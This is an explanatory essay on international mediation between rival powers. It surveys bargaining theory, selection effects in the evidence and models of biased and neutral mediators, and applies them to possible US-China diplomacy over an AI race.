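# Third-Party Mediation Between Rival Powers: What Makes a Convener Effective, in Peace Talks and in AI Diplomacy

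## What mediators do and how their success is measured

In international mediation, an outsider helps the parties to a dispute look for an agreement that each remains free to refuse. The outsider can be a state, an international organisation, a private group or one person. About 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator, according to a count cited in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010). Two-thirds of formal peace agreements carry the signature of at least one third party, according to the data report *Third parties in peace agreements*.

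Could a third state mediate between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, and what kind of state would it have to be? It might need to be powerful, trusted by one side, or too small to worry either. The two governments already talk directly. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reported that they agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. An outsider would therefore have to offer something that direct talks lack. Most of the evidence on what outsiders can offer comes from wars and military crises.

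### Mediation and its neighbours

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party, with the consent of two or more parties, helps them prevent, manage or resolve a conflict. The political scientist Jacob Bercovitch's definition, quoted in Hellmüller's *Knowledge production on mediation* (2023), also requires the outsider to work "without resorting to physical force or invoking the authority of law". Consent is seldom settled in one step. The United Nations describes parties that at first agree to discuss one issue, or signal their agreement through back channels, and later withdraw it when a faction breaks away.

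Several other activities are closely related to mediation. Good offices means making contact between the parties, carrying messages and giving advice that has no legal force, according to UIA's encyclopedia entry *Mediation*. Hosting can involve even less, with a government providing a building and guards but staying out of the talks. A convener does more, bringing the parties together and running the meeting, whether or not it also proposes terms. In arbitration, the parties let an outsider decide and commit to accepting the decision. States very rarely do this with a major dispute, according to Beardsley's doctoral thesis, *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006). Enforcement means using penalties or troops to make a party keep its word. Mediation can overlap with enforcement because some mediators offer to monitor a deal or threaten to punish a breach, although the United Nations suggests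 that others may be better placed to help carry out an agreement.

Researchers sort what mediators do into three styles. Facilitation means hosting talks and passing information between the parties. Formulation means proposing terms. Manipulation means using leverage, the ability to change the consequences of agreement or refusal through rewards, penalties or a threat to walk away. The Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi used an extreme form of manipulation when he mediated between North and South Yemen in 1972. According to an account that Beardsley repeats, he threatened to hold both delegation heads captive if they failed to agree and offered both sides money if they succeeded.

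That is hard to fit under any definition that rules out force. It would not count under Global PeaceHub's published definition for its database of mediation events, which covers only "non-coercive facilitation". The amount of mediation counted therefore depends on the definition used, and official labels are a poor guide. Cho and Landau (2023), in *In Search of the Golden Formula*, note that practitioners sometimes say "facilitation" instead of "mediation" because the parties prefer it or the politics are delicate.

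Talks also differ by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, Track II talks are only between people outside government, such as academics, and Track 1.5 talks include both. Unofficial talks can continue through long gaps in official ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security while discussing whether government-to-government AI talks might resume.

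### Why a costly dispute goes unsettled

A mediator can help only if something stops the parties from settling by themselves. That obstacle is not obvious, because war costs lives and money, and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the fighting would produce.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave this puzzle its standard form with a game in which two players divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so neither will accept less than that, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In whole dollars, these splits run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. They make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both parties prefer to continued conflict.

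More generally, let the whole stake be 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be what the war would cost each side. A will fight rather than accept a share below *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will fight rather than let A have more than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The shares in between form the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so a more costly war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The result assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking and that they can divide the stake or make up the difference with side payments. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually reasonable.

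One reason rational governments may miss an available deal is private information. Suppose two players are dividing $100 and each is sure of winning a fight. Each then values the fight at $80, so their demands add up to $160 and no split will satisfy both. Two rational players with the same facts would agree on the odds, so the disagreement must come from something only one of them knows, such as the state of its army, its battle plan, or its resolve (how willing it is to bear the costs of conflict rather than concede). Telling each other may not settle the disagreement, because a party that seems stronger or more stubborn than it is gets a better split. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and each discounts what it hears. Disclosing a battle plan may also spoil the plan. Sometimes a party ends up fighting to demonstrate strength or resolve that the other side would not otherwise believe.

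The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party expects the other to break it later. This can happen even when both sides have full information. Fearon models a declining state, B, facing a rising one, A. Suppose, for example, that they dispute a stake that yields 1 a year for ever, and that each year's income is valued at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the stake. B would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on.

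Fighting now is worth 6 to B (0.7 × 10 − 1). Next year a weakened B could get only 2 by fighting (0.3 × 10 − 1), so A will need to offer it no more than that. Even if A gives up the entire stake this year, peace is worth only 2.8 to B (1 now plus 0.9 × 2 later), so B attacks. Yet a permanent split that gave B between 60 and 80 per cent a year would have left both better off than war. A would promise such a split today, but nothing would hold A to the promise once A is strong. In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears an invasion.

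Powell (2006) generalised the point: large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in several settings that look unrelated. A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If whoever moves first in the $100 game wins three times in four, attacking first is worth $55 to each side, so no division of $100 can make both prefer not to attack.

The three styles fit this picture fairly well. In the $100 game, a facilitator or a formulator helps the players find a split within the existing range of $31 to $69. A manipulator moves the ends of that range by making refusal worse or agreement better for the players, and may stay on to punish whoever breaks the deal. Beardsley makes the same distinction between integrating the parties' existing interests and making refusal worse for them.

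### Four measures of success

Governments and scholars define successful mediation in different ways. Hellmüller examined 64 articles, 78 per cent of which tried to explain effectiveness. Some of these counted the start of mediation as a success, but more looked at whether the parties signed a document, how good the text was, or whether fewer people died. Four measures are enough for most purposes: talks held, agreement signed, agreement kept, and tension reduced.

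A mediator can do well on one of these measures and badly on the next. Norway began mediating between the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers, the main Tamil rebel group, in January 2000. It secured talks and, in 2002, a fairly stable ceasefire. When Beardsley wrote about the case in 2006, the process had made no further progress on the issues that had caused the war, and Norway had few rewards or penalties of its own to use in South Asia.

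Pressure tends to produce the opposite results to Norway's patient hosting. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared mediation styles in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did most to raise the chance of a formal agreement and end the immediate crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension over the long term. A Swedish research review, EBA (2017), likewise associates coercive mediation with faster but sometimes less durable agreements.

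The bargaining range may explain why. Suppose each player in the $100 game overestimates its chance of winning at four in five. Each then values the fight at $60, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. A mediator who adds $30 in aid can offer them $65 each, and they sign. If the aid stops and neither has revised its estimate, each holds $50 and would rather fight. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, argues that in real crises the mediator's incentives bring the parties to terms, but the mediator's influence fades and leaves a deal less durable than one they would have reached alone.

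Whether talks took place is the most basic measure of success, but it can mislead, because a party that expects to grow stronger has good reason to meet with a mediator and stall. A state hoping to bring Washington and Beijing together on AI could most easily claim success by holding a well-attended meeting, but that would be the weakest evidence that either government had changed its plans.

### Which disputes get a mediator

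Comparing mediated disputes with unmediated ones can be a badly misleading test of mediation, because mediators are not assigned to disputes at random.

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 50 are hard and 50 are easy. Without a mediator, 20 per cent of the hard disputes and 60 per cent of the easy ones would settle. A mediator raises the chance of settlement by ten percentage points in either kind. Mediators take 40 of the hard disputes and 10 of the easy ones.

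| | Hard disputes | Easy disputes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mediator | 12 of 40 settle | 7 of 10 settle | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Without a mediator | 2 of 10 settle | 24 of 40 settle | 26 of 50 (52%) |

In this example, mediators improved the odds in every dispute they took, but the last column alone makes them look harmful. Researchers call this distortion a selection effect. It can also make mediators look more helpful than they are. If they took 40 easy disputes and 10 hard ones, the success rates would be 62 per cent with mediation and 28 per cent without, although mediation still added only ten points. Comparing disputes of equal difficulty would recover the true figure, but difficulty depends largely on what the parties privately know and fear, which they hide.

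Beardsley describes one case that, taken alone, makes mediation look highly effective and another that makes it look useless. Many credit President Carter with the peace between Egypt and Israel because he mediated at Camp David in 1978. But both sides had already learned from five wars how damaging fighting was, the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat had made the decisive trip to Jerusalem the year before, and neither government could risk alienating the United States by letting the talks collapse. In the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002, a series of mediators failed before South Africa secured a durable agreement after several rounds of talks. Seven states and several rebel groups were fighting, and some could loot minerals and gather recruits while others talked.

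The tendency for mediators to get hard cases shows up in large datasets. Gartner and Bercovitch (2006), in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, analysed more than 1,400 settlements and found that mediated ones were more likely to be short-lived, except where non-state actors took part. They argue that mediators get the tough cases, whose settlements tend to break, although mediation itself helps settlements last. One of their methods estimates which disputes end up in the sample, then adjusts its estimate of the outcome accordingly. Beardsley took a similar approach to crisis data and found that mediation still helped, and that several factors that had seemed to have no effect, including the type of mediator, did matter. These corrections depend on an accurate model of which disputes get a mediator, which is the part researchers know least about.

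Mediators' choices about which disputes to take on further complicate measuring their success. Beardsley explains the presence of weak mediators in bloody wars by arguing that peace is a public good, so capable states have a reason to leave the work to others. An abstract reprinted in Social Science Space's *The study of conflict mediation by political scientists* (2012) argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on, a claim that relies on biased mediators being relatively ineffective.

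Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets a mediator. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) had people negotiate simulated crises, and found that mediation led to more agreements, shorter crises and more satisfied negotiators. This is good evidence that mediators help people reach a deal. The experiments could not test whether mediators help people keep one because, as Beardsley points out, deals in the simulation took effect automatically, so the commitment problem never arose.

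### Who does the research, and on which wars

The 64 articles in Hellmüller's sample came from the two leading peace research journals with the most work on mediation. Of the single-author articles, 47 per cent came from western Europe and 38 per cent from the United States. No author worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America, eastern Europe or the Middle East. Half the articles were quantitative, nearly half used the kind of bargaining theory described above, and the last purely qualitative one appeared in 2008. Fieldwork and memoirs by mediators appear in books and lower-ranked journals. The statistical results therefore favour outcomes that are easy to count, such as signatures, over those that are harder to count, such as changes of mind.

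For *Peacemaking in Trouble*, Waldman (2024) asked 86 practitioners what would make mediation more effective. They mostly described what was wrong with it, drawing heavily on Track I and Track 1.5 work in civil wars with foreign involvement. Their testimony has no comparison group, but it covers problems that datasets miss, such as unsuitable appointments and states using talks as cover for their own aims.

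Several of the studies above use data on crises from 1918 to 2001. Kreutz and Cárdenas (2025) cover individual mediators in armed conflicts and deadly clashes between states from 1989 to 2019. PeaceRep's *Mediation in 2025* counts 1,344 mediation and related events in eight settings: Israel, Syria, Sudan, Libya, South Sudan, Yemen, Afghanistan and Mali. None of these conflicts closely resembles a dispute over AI between two great powers at peace, so the bargaining logic in these studies can be applied to such a dispute more safely than the percentages can.

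## When a mediator's word is believed

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the United States tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, sent an envoy to see Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, alone. The envoy told him in Spanish that if the talks failed, Britain would fight and the United States would support it. The warning was true, but Argentina ignored it. By Haig's account, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

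In 1999 Serbian forces were driving Albanians out of Kosovo, and NATO was bombing Serbia to stop them. After nearly three months the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, which were only slightly better than those he had rejected before the bombing.

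In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that the difference lay in who gave the warning. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British. He would have wanted Argentina to believe that Britain would fight even if he had doubted it himself, so Galtieri learned little from his warning. Russia was on Serbia's side and had no wish to frighten Milosevic into an unnecessary concession, so when it told him that he had to concede, he had reason to believe it.

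In an earlier draft of the article, Kydd (2002) writes that NATO sought a mediator who leaned towards its enemy, Serbia, because nobody else could convince Serbia of NATO's resolve.

The two cases illustrate the argument but cannot prove it. Serbia had endured months of bombing by the time Chernomyrdin arrived, so it had stronger evidence of NATO's resolve than Argentina had of Britain's while the British fleet was still sailing south. Kydd also cites Andrew Stigler's counter-argument that Russia's preferences were no longer aligned with Milosevic's and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

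### A model of the warning

Economists call messages like Haig's cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them. Listeners believe cheap talk only if the sender has a reason to be truthful, or at least no reason to lie. A stranger who asks the time can trust the answer because nobody gains by giving the wrong one, but a government that claims it will fight may be bluffing. Kydd asks when a mediator has as little reason to lie as the person giving the time.

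His model has a party 1 that is content with the present division of some stake, a party 2 that may or may not be, and a mediator. In the Falklands, Argentina was party 1 once it held the islands, and Britain was party 2. Events run in this order:

1. Chance fixes what a conflict would cost party 2. The lower the cost, the higher its resolve. Party 2 knows the cost and party 1 does not.
2. The mediator receives a signal, which may be wrong, about whether party 2 would fight over the present division.
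3. The mediator tells party 1 what the signal was, or lies about it.
4. Party 1 offers party 2 a share of the stake.
5. Party 2 accepts the offer or fights.

Kydd illustrates the model with a stake worth 1, of which party 1 holds 0.6 and party 2 holds 0.4. If they fight, party 1 has a 40 per cent chance of taking everything and party 2 has a 60 per cent chance. Party 1's cost of fighting is 0.3, while party 2's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 to party 2, minus its cost. There is a 50 per cent chance that this cost is below 0.2, in which case party 2 would rather fight than keep its 0.4.

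Party 1 can guarantee peace by offering 0.6, which party 2 would accept even if fighting cost it nothing. Suppose party 1 offers 0.6 − *z* instead. Party 2 will then fight if its cost of fighting is below *z*, which has a probability of 2.5*z*. Party 1 gets 0.4 + *z* if there is a deal and 0.1 on average if there is a conflict (0.4 less its cost of 0.3). Its expected return is 0.4 + 0.25*z* − 2.5*z*², which is highest when *z* is 0.05. Without a mediator, then, party 1 offers 0.55 and runs a 12.5 per cent risk of conflict. A larger offer would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce party 1's expected return.

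The mediator's signal is right 60 per cent of the time. If it indicates that party 2 will not fight over the present division, the chance that party 2 is ready to fight falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If party 1 believes the signal, it maximises 0.4 + 0.4*z* − 2*z*², holds back 0.1 and offers 0.50. If the signal indicates that party 2 will fight, the chance rises to 60 per cent, and party 1 offers about 0.583.

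The mediator can give either report after either signal, and the true risk of conflict depends on both:

| Mediator's signal about party 2 | Mediator's report to party 1 | Offer | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will not fight | Truth | 0.50 | 20% |
| Will not fight | Lie | 0.583 | 3.3% |
| Will fight | Truth | 0.583 | 5% |
| Will fight | Lie | 0.50 | 30% |

Reporting that party 2 will fight makes conflict less likely, whatever the mediator has learned. A mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict will therefore always report it. Party 1 can work this out, so it ignores the report and offers 0.55, as it would without a mediator.

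### How much bias honesty takes

Kydd defines bias by the mediator's preferences, not her manner or methods. Given any two settlements, one better for party 1 and the other better for party 2, a mediator who prefers the first is biased towards party 1, and one who is indifferent between them is neutral. In the model, a bias of 1 means that she cares as much as party 1 does about the size of party 1's share, and a bias of 0 means that she does not care about it at all. Whatever her bias, she also suffers a cost if there is a conflict. In Kydd's example this cost is 0.3, the same as party 1's.

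A mediator biased towards party 1 has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, because an exaggerated warning makes party 1 give away too much. After a "will not fight" signal, telling the truth raises party 1's expected share, including what it expects from a conflict, from about 0.416 to 0.480. It also raises the mediator's expected loss from conflict from 0.01 to 0.06. The gain of 0.064, multiplied by her bias, exceeds the loss of 0.05 only if her bias is above about 0.78.

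A mediator who is too biased also loses her credibility. After a "will fight" signal, she would want party 1 to stand firm, even at a risk party 1 would not choose for itself. Lying would raise party 1's expected share by about 0.054 and her expected cost of conflict by 0.075, so she lies if her bias is above about 1.38. She is honest after either signal if her bias is between 0.78 and 1.38.

Both limits on the mediator's bias are proportional to her loss from a conflict. If she would lose 0.03 instead of 0.3, a bias between 0.078 and 0.138 would be enough. She can be honest if she weighs a concession against a conflict roughly as party 1 does. A distant state that slightly prefers party 1 may therefore be believable if it has little to lose from a conflict, while a neighbour with the same preference and a great deal to lose may not be.

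Honest advice does not always reduce the risk of conflict. In this example the average risk with an honest mediator is 12.5 per cent, the same as with none, because party 1 takes bigger risks after reassuring news and smaller ones after alarming news. Party 1 still gains slightly, because it can fit its offer to the circumstances. The mediator needs better information to reduce the risk. If her signal were right 80 per cent of the time, the average risk would fall to 10 per cent, and she would stay honest with any bias between 0.375 and 6. If it were right 70 per cent of the time, the risk would rise to 13.75 per cent. Kydd concludes that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict, but by his own numbers that depends on how much the mediator knows.

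A suitable mediator may be hard to find, because she has to favour one side and know something about the other. Haig had worked with British officials for years, which gave him a good idea of whether Britain would fight, but Kydd thinks it also made him partial to them. Even a suitable mediator may have no effect, since the model always allows an outcome in which party 1 ignores her and she has no reason to choose her words carefully.

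Other modellers have reached different answers partly because they mean something else by bias. According to Kydd's *The Honest Broker* (2005), Robert Rauchhaus finds that neutral mediators can be believed, but a neutral mediator in his model has a favourite settlement that lies between the two on offer. Kydd would not call her neutral, because she cares what the settlement is. In a model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, a mediator biased towards one party does not mind war, and the parties do not believe her. In all three models, a mediator who wants only peace has no credibility.

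### Vouching for the other side

In other disputes, two governments may both prefer a mutual limit to no limit, but each fears that the other will sign and then cheat. The mediator's task is then to reassure rather than to warn. If she has seen how each side kept an earlier promise, she can tell the other side.

In Kydd's model, each side either cooperates or defects. If its partner cooperates, a trustworthy party prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy one prefers to defect. The mediator gains if both sides cooperate and gets nothing if neither does. The result depends on her payoff when one side defects and the other cooperates.

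Suppose that A will cooperate with B only if the mediator vouches for B, and that the mediator gains 1 if both cooperate. After a good report on B's past conduct, she thinks B is 80 per cent likely to cooperate, and after a bad one, 30 per cent. If she does not mind B cheating, vouching for B after a bad report is worth 0.3 to her and a warning is worth nothing, so she vouches for B whatever the report and A learns nothing from her approval. If she loses 1 when B cheats, vouching for B is worth 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) after a good report and −0.4 (0.3 − 0.7) after a bad one. She then vouches for B only when the report is good, so A can rely on her.

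Kydd calls such a mediator exploitation-averse, meaning that she would rather see no deal than a deal that one side exploits. Her word is believable only if this aversion is strong enough. In the example, a mediator who loses less than about 0.43 when one side cheats still vouches for B after the bad report. A mediator who takes B's side, and is pleased when B gets away with cheating A, always vouches for B.

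Kydd (2006) writes in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* that a mediator biased towards one side will be ineffective at building trust, and so will one who is interested only in promoting cooperation. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a mediator must be biased, but the two models agree about what a partisan can do. A mediator who favours A can honestly tell A whether B is trustworthy, because she does not want A to suffer, but she cannot be honest with B about A. That is enough for a warning about resolve, which has to convince only the side she favours, but a mutual limit requires both sides to believe her.

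An even-handed mediator can still care about the outcome. Kydd finds that exploitation aversion can come from preferring settlements near the middle. A mediator with this preference dislikes it when one side breaks a peace deal by surprise, because that makes an outright win more likely. To be believed, she must also find war tolerable, since otherwise she will vouch for anybody to prevent it. When George Mitchell, the former American senator, began mediating in Northern Ireland, he assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Kydd remarks that, taken literally, this would have been a reason not to trust him.

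Reputation can partly make up for what a mediator lacks. In a version of the model where the parties dismiss a mediator who has vouched for a cheat, the prospect of future work keeps moderately biased or indifferent mediators honest. This works best for mediators who expect to be asked again. Kydd suggests the United Nations and the Scandinavian countries as examples. He contrasts them with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from an Israeli-Palestinian deal and was unlikely to get another chance on that scale.

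### Where the mediator's knowledge comes from

In both of Kydd's models, the mediator already has some information when talks begin. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a mediator who knows only what the parties tell her adds nothing to direct talks, whichever side she favours.

In Kydd's numerical example, a party 2 that does not want to fight receives 0.50 if party 1 knows this and 0.583 if party 1 thinks it would fight. If party 1 trusts the mediator, party 2 therefore has an incentive to persuade the mediator that it would fight. If party 1 does not trust the mediator, party 2 can safely admit the truth, because the admission will have no effect. So the mediator can obtain the truth or pass it on convincingly, but not both.

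Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of bargaining, the parties can achieve without a mediator anything they could achieve through one. In this class, each side is unsure how costly the other finds war, and either can refuse a settlement and fight. The proof shows that the parties can copy any mediator. A mediator's plan is a rule, perhaps with an element of chance, for turning what the parties tell her into proposals. The parties could apply the same rule themselves by stating their costs openly and each naming a random number. Adding the numbers and keeping only the part after the decimal point gives a draw that neither side can rig, which can replace any chance in the mediator's plan. Each party can threaten to fight if the other departs from the result.

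A mediator who carries information therefore needs her own source for it. When the American official Robert Gates visited India and Pakistan during their crisis of 1990, he showed both governments what American intelligence and war games indicated about the consequences of a war. Such intelligence can reveal troop movements or the likely course of a campaign, but is much less likely to reveal how much pain a leader is prepared to accept.

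In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), the economist Andrés Salamanca objects that in the Falklands case, Haig probably learned of Britain's resolve from the British government itself. If so, Galtieri had a second reason to doubt Haig's warning, since Britain would have wanted Haig to believe in its resolve whether or not it was real.

The statistical support for Fey and Ramsay's claim is suggestive but not strong. They cite Burcu Savun, who measured mediators' information by their diplomatic posts, trade and alliances with the parties. She estimated the chance of success at about 40 per cent for the best-informed mediators and 1.4 per cent for those with no such ties. But a state with these ties also has influence over the parties, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of information.

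Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed 688 disputes, most of them after 1945. Third parties who acted as go-betweens before any outside fact-finding had no significant effect on ending a dispute, but the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. A separate category that combined arbitration with getting negotiations started did have a significant effect, which is somewhat encouraging for conveners. In the laboratory crises run by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, even mediators who knew only what the negotiators told them brought about more agreements, which the theorem does not predict. These mediators did not make the crises shorter or the outcomes more profitable for the negotiators.

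Go-betweens can still be useful. Fey and Ramsay compare mediated talks with direct ones, but some governments have no embassy in each other's capital or cannot be seen talking to each other. For them, a go-between may be the only way to talk.

### Mediators who blur what they hear

Fey and Ramsay's result depends on what the parties are hiding, which in their model is the cost of war. A government that learns its rival finds war painful may bargain harder, but its own prospects in a war don't change. Military strength is different, because discovering that a rival is weak makes fighting it more attractive. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study disputes in which strength is the secret. They find that a mediator with no information of her own can reduce the risk of war by withholding part of what she hears.

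*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a simplified version, the easiest to follow, in which a strong party always defeats a weak one. Suppose two parties dispute a stake of 1, war would destroy 30 per cent of it, and each party has an even chance of being strong. A strong party would get 0.7 by fighting a weak one, and two equals would get 0.35 each. A strong party that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects 0.525 from war and will not accept half.

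The mediator meets each party alone, asks whether it is strong, and follows a plan that both know in advance:

- If both report that they are weak, she proposes half each.
- If only one reports that it is strong, she proposes 0.7 for that party five times in eight, and half each the other three times.
- If both report that they are strong, she proposes half each half of the time. Otherwise she walks out and they fight.

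Under this plan, both parties tell the mediator the truth and accept its proposals. A strong party that is offered half cannot tell whether its rival is also strong (a probability of 4/7) or is weak and the mediator is keeping its secret. Fighting is worth 0.5 on average (4/7 × 0.35 + 3/7 × 0.7), the same as the offer, so the party has no reason to refuse. A weak party expects 0.4375 whether it is honest or pretends to be strong, because pretending sometimes leads to a war that it loses. War breaks out only when both parties are strong and the mediator walks out, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time.

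If the parties announced their strength to each other instead, a strong party would always know when its rival was weak and would insist on 0.7. Weak parties would then have more to gain by pretending to be strong. To deter them, talks between two parties that both claimed to be strong would have to collapse four times in five, and the overall risk of war would be 20 per cent. Hörner and colleagues show that in disputes like this a mediator who can only recommend a settlement does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce one.

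The plan depends on the mediator's willingness to walk out. When both parties have told her that they are strong, she could prevent a war by proposing an equal split. But if they expect her to do this, weak parties will claim to be strong and the plan will fail. A mediator who cannot bear to leave is again a poor one, this time because her threat to leave is empty. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may do no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to leaving.

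Casella and colleagues tested the plan with a computer as the mediator, so there was no doubt that it would follow the rules. Their subjects were more honest with the computer than with each other, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach peace any more often. Part of the reason is that, with the numbers above, a strong party offered half is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak parties lie, a rival who claims to be strong is slightly less likely to be strong, and fighting becomes the better choice. The subjects' mistakes reduced their own payoffs only a little but led to a good deal of conflict.

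### When a mediator can tie her own hands

In Kydd's models, the mediator decides what to report after she learns the information, so her preferences matter a great deal. If she can instead commit beforehand to a known plan for what to report, as in the model of Hörner and colleagues, the parties can judge the plan and worry less about her sympathies. Several recent models apply this idea to biased mediators.

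Salamanca's model has an informed party and an uninformed one that must make a decision. Suppose a government must decide how strict a new inspection system should be, and only a company knows whether a danger is low or high. On a scale of strictness, the government would choose 1 for a low danger and 2.5 for a high one, while the company would prefer 0.6 and 1.6. If the danger is high, the company would prefer strictness 1 to 2.5, because 1 is closer to 1.6. It will therefore claim that the danger is low even when it is high, so the government will not believe it.

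A mediator can help by being vague according to a rule she announces in advance. If the company tells her that the danger is high, she always recommends 2.2. If it tells her that the danger is low, she recommends 1 three times in four and 2.2 the fourth time. When the danger is high, 1 and 2.2 are equally far from the company's preferred 1.6, so it gains nothing by lying. If the government initially thought high and low danger equally likely, then on hearing 2.2 it puts the probability of high danger at 80 per cent, and 2.2 is its best choice on those odds. The government learns less than the full truth, but more than the company would have told it directly.

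Salamanca calls a mediator biased towards a party if her plan is the one that serves that party best on average. In the example, the same plan is best for both the company and the government, so her bias makes no difference, and Salamanca finds that this is so in most cases. Bias matters when the government's preferred decision varies with the facts more than twice as much as the company's does. In the example, it varies 1.5 times as much. Above the threshold, a mediator who favours the informed side will protect that side by passing nothing on, so only one who favours the uninformed decider is useful. The informed party may refuse such a mediator, however, since in these cases it loses on average when its information is passed on. In Kydd's account, too, the useful bias is towards the party that has to be persuaded.

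Kim and Lee (2024) find in *Biased Mediation* that parties who know little about each other will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too strong, and that such a mediator can then be as effective at securing peace as a neutral one. The mediator gives the side she favours a larger share and the other side a better chance of a peaceful settlement, so the disfavoured side has a reason to accept her even though it knows she is biased.

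The disagreement with Kydd depends on whether real mediators can bind themselves in this way. A professional with a published procedure and a career to protect perhaps can, but a foreign minister who receives alarming news during a crisis would find it much harder, so Kydd's assumption looks more realistic in that case.

### Two questions about an AI rival

Suppose two rival governments are developing advanced AI, and the one that is ahead is thinking of offering to slow down, hoping its rival will not start an all-out race. It does not know whether the rival is resolved enough to race anyway unless the offer is larger. An outsider who wants only to prevent a race will always advise a larger offer, so the leading government should discount that advice. In Kydd's 2003 model, it should listen to a friend, who also dislikes unnecessary concessions. If the United States were ahead, a close American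 ally could warn that the offer was too small more credibly than a neutral state or a partner of China, provided the ally knew something about China that Washington did not.

That condition is hard to meet. A third state might learn about chip purchases, power supplies or data centre construction on its own. A government's willingness to bear the cost of a race is harder to observe. If the ally has only China's word for it, Fey and Ramsay's result applies, and Washington learns no more than it would by asking China directly.

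Once both governments are willing to accept a mutual limit, the second question is whether each can trust the other to keep to it. In Kydd's 2006 model, a mediator is more credible if it would rather have no limit than one that a side secretly breaks. Such a mediator might be a state that would suffer if either power gained a hidden lead and that could detect one independently. An ally of one side could reassure its friend but not the rival, while an organisation whose reputation depended on getting a deal signed would have a motive to vouch for both. A mediator that expected to oversee later agreements would have more reason to be careful than a leader seeking a single success.

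Sometimes the secret would be how capable a rival's unreleased AI systems are. If a government would be more inclined to race after learning that it was ahead, this secret resembles the hidden strength in the model of Hörner and colleagues. They would favour a mediator who hears both sides in confidence, sometimes proposes equal terms to unequal parties, and is willing to walk out. The laboratory results give little reason to expect much from this approach unless both governments reported their capabilities almost perfectly truthfully.

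Even a well-chosen mediator can report only what a government intends or is able to do now. If the balance of AI capabilities is shifting quickly, an honest report does not solve Fearon's commitment problem.

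## Whether neutral or biased mediators get better results

Kydd's theory predicts that biased mediators do better, while Rauchhaus's predicts that impartial ones do. Researchers have tested the question in laboratory experiments with students, in river and border disputes between states, and in civil wars. In civil wars, mediators close to the government have a better record of getting settlements than neutral ones. Teams that include a friend of each side also do well in civil wars, as long as the teams are small. The results for disputes between states conflict, but neutral mediators did better in the study closest to a peacetime rivalry.

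### Ties and conduct

In 1996 the psychologists Peter Carnevale and Sharon Arad tested the effects of a mediator's ties to the parties separately from those of the mediator's conduct. Carnevale and Choi (2000) describe the experiment in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*. University students played negotiators, and a computer programme played the mediator, recommending settlements. The researchers varied whether students expected the mediator to be on their own side or their opponent's, and whether the recommendations were even-handed or slanted.

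Mediators' conduct mattered more than their ties, and students rated the even-handed mediators as the fairest. But students' expectations also mattered. An unfavourable proposal seemed fairer to a student who thought the mediator was on her side, an effect the researchers call "cushioning". When a student expected the mediator to favour her opponent, clearly balanced proposals made the mediator more acceptable to her, which they call "fairness pays".

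Carnevale and Choi also describe a real case of a mediator with closer ties to one side acting evenhandedly. When the Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966, his government was closer to India, but he kept Soviet press coverage of the two countries balanced and even alternated which country was named first.

The experiment measured what students thought of the mediator, not whether parties kept an agreement. The students also knew only what the researchers told them about the mediator, whereas a government can draw on decades of the mediator's behaviour. Good manners during talks therefore probably matter less to governments than they did to the students.

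### Disputes between states

Christopher Gelpi's *Alliances as Instruments of Intra-Allied Control* (1999), cited in Isak Svensson's *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), found that in conflicts between states, mediators allied to one of the parties were more likely to succeed than mediators with no alliance. An ally can restrain its partner because it has support it can withhold. Carnevale and Choi describe a management negotiator in American labour relations who accepted a pro-labour mediator because that mediator had the best chance of moving a stubborn union.

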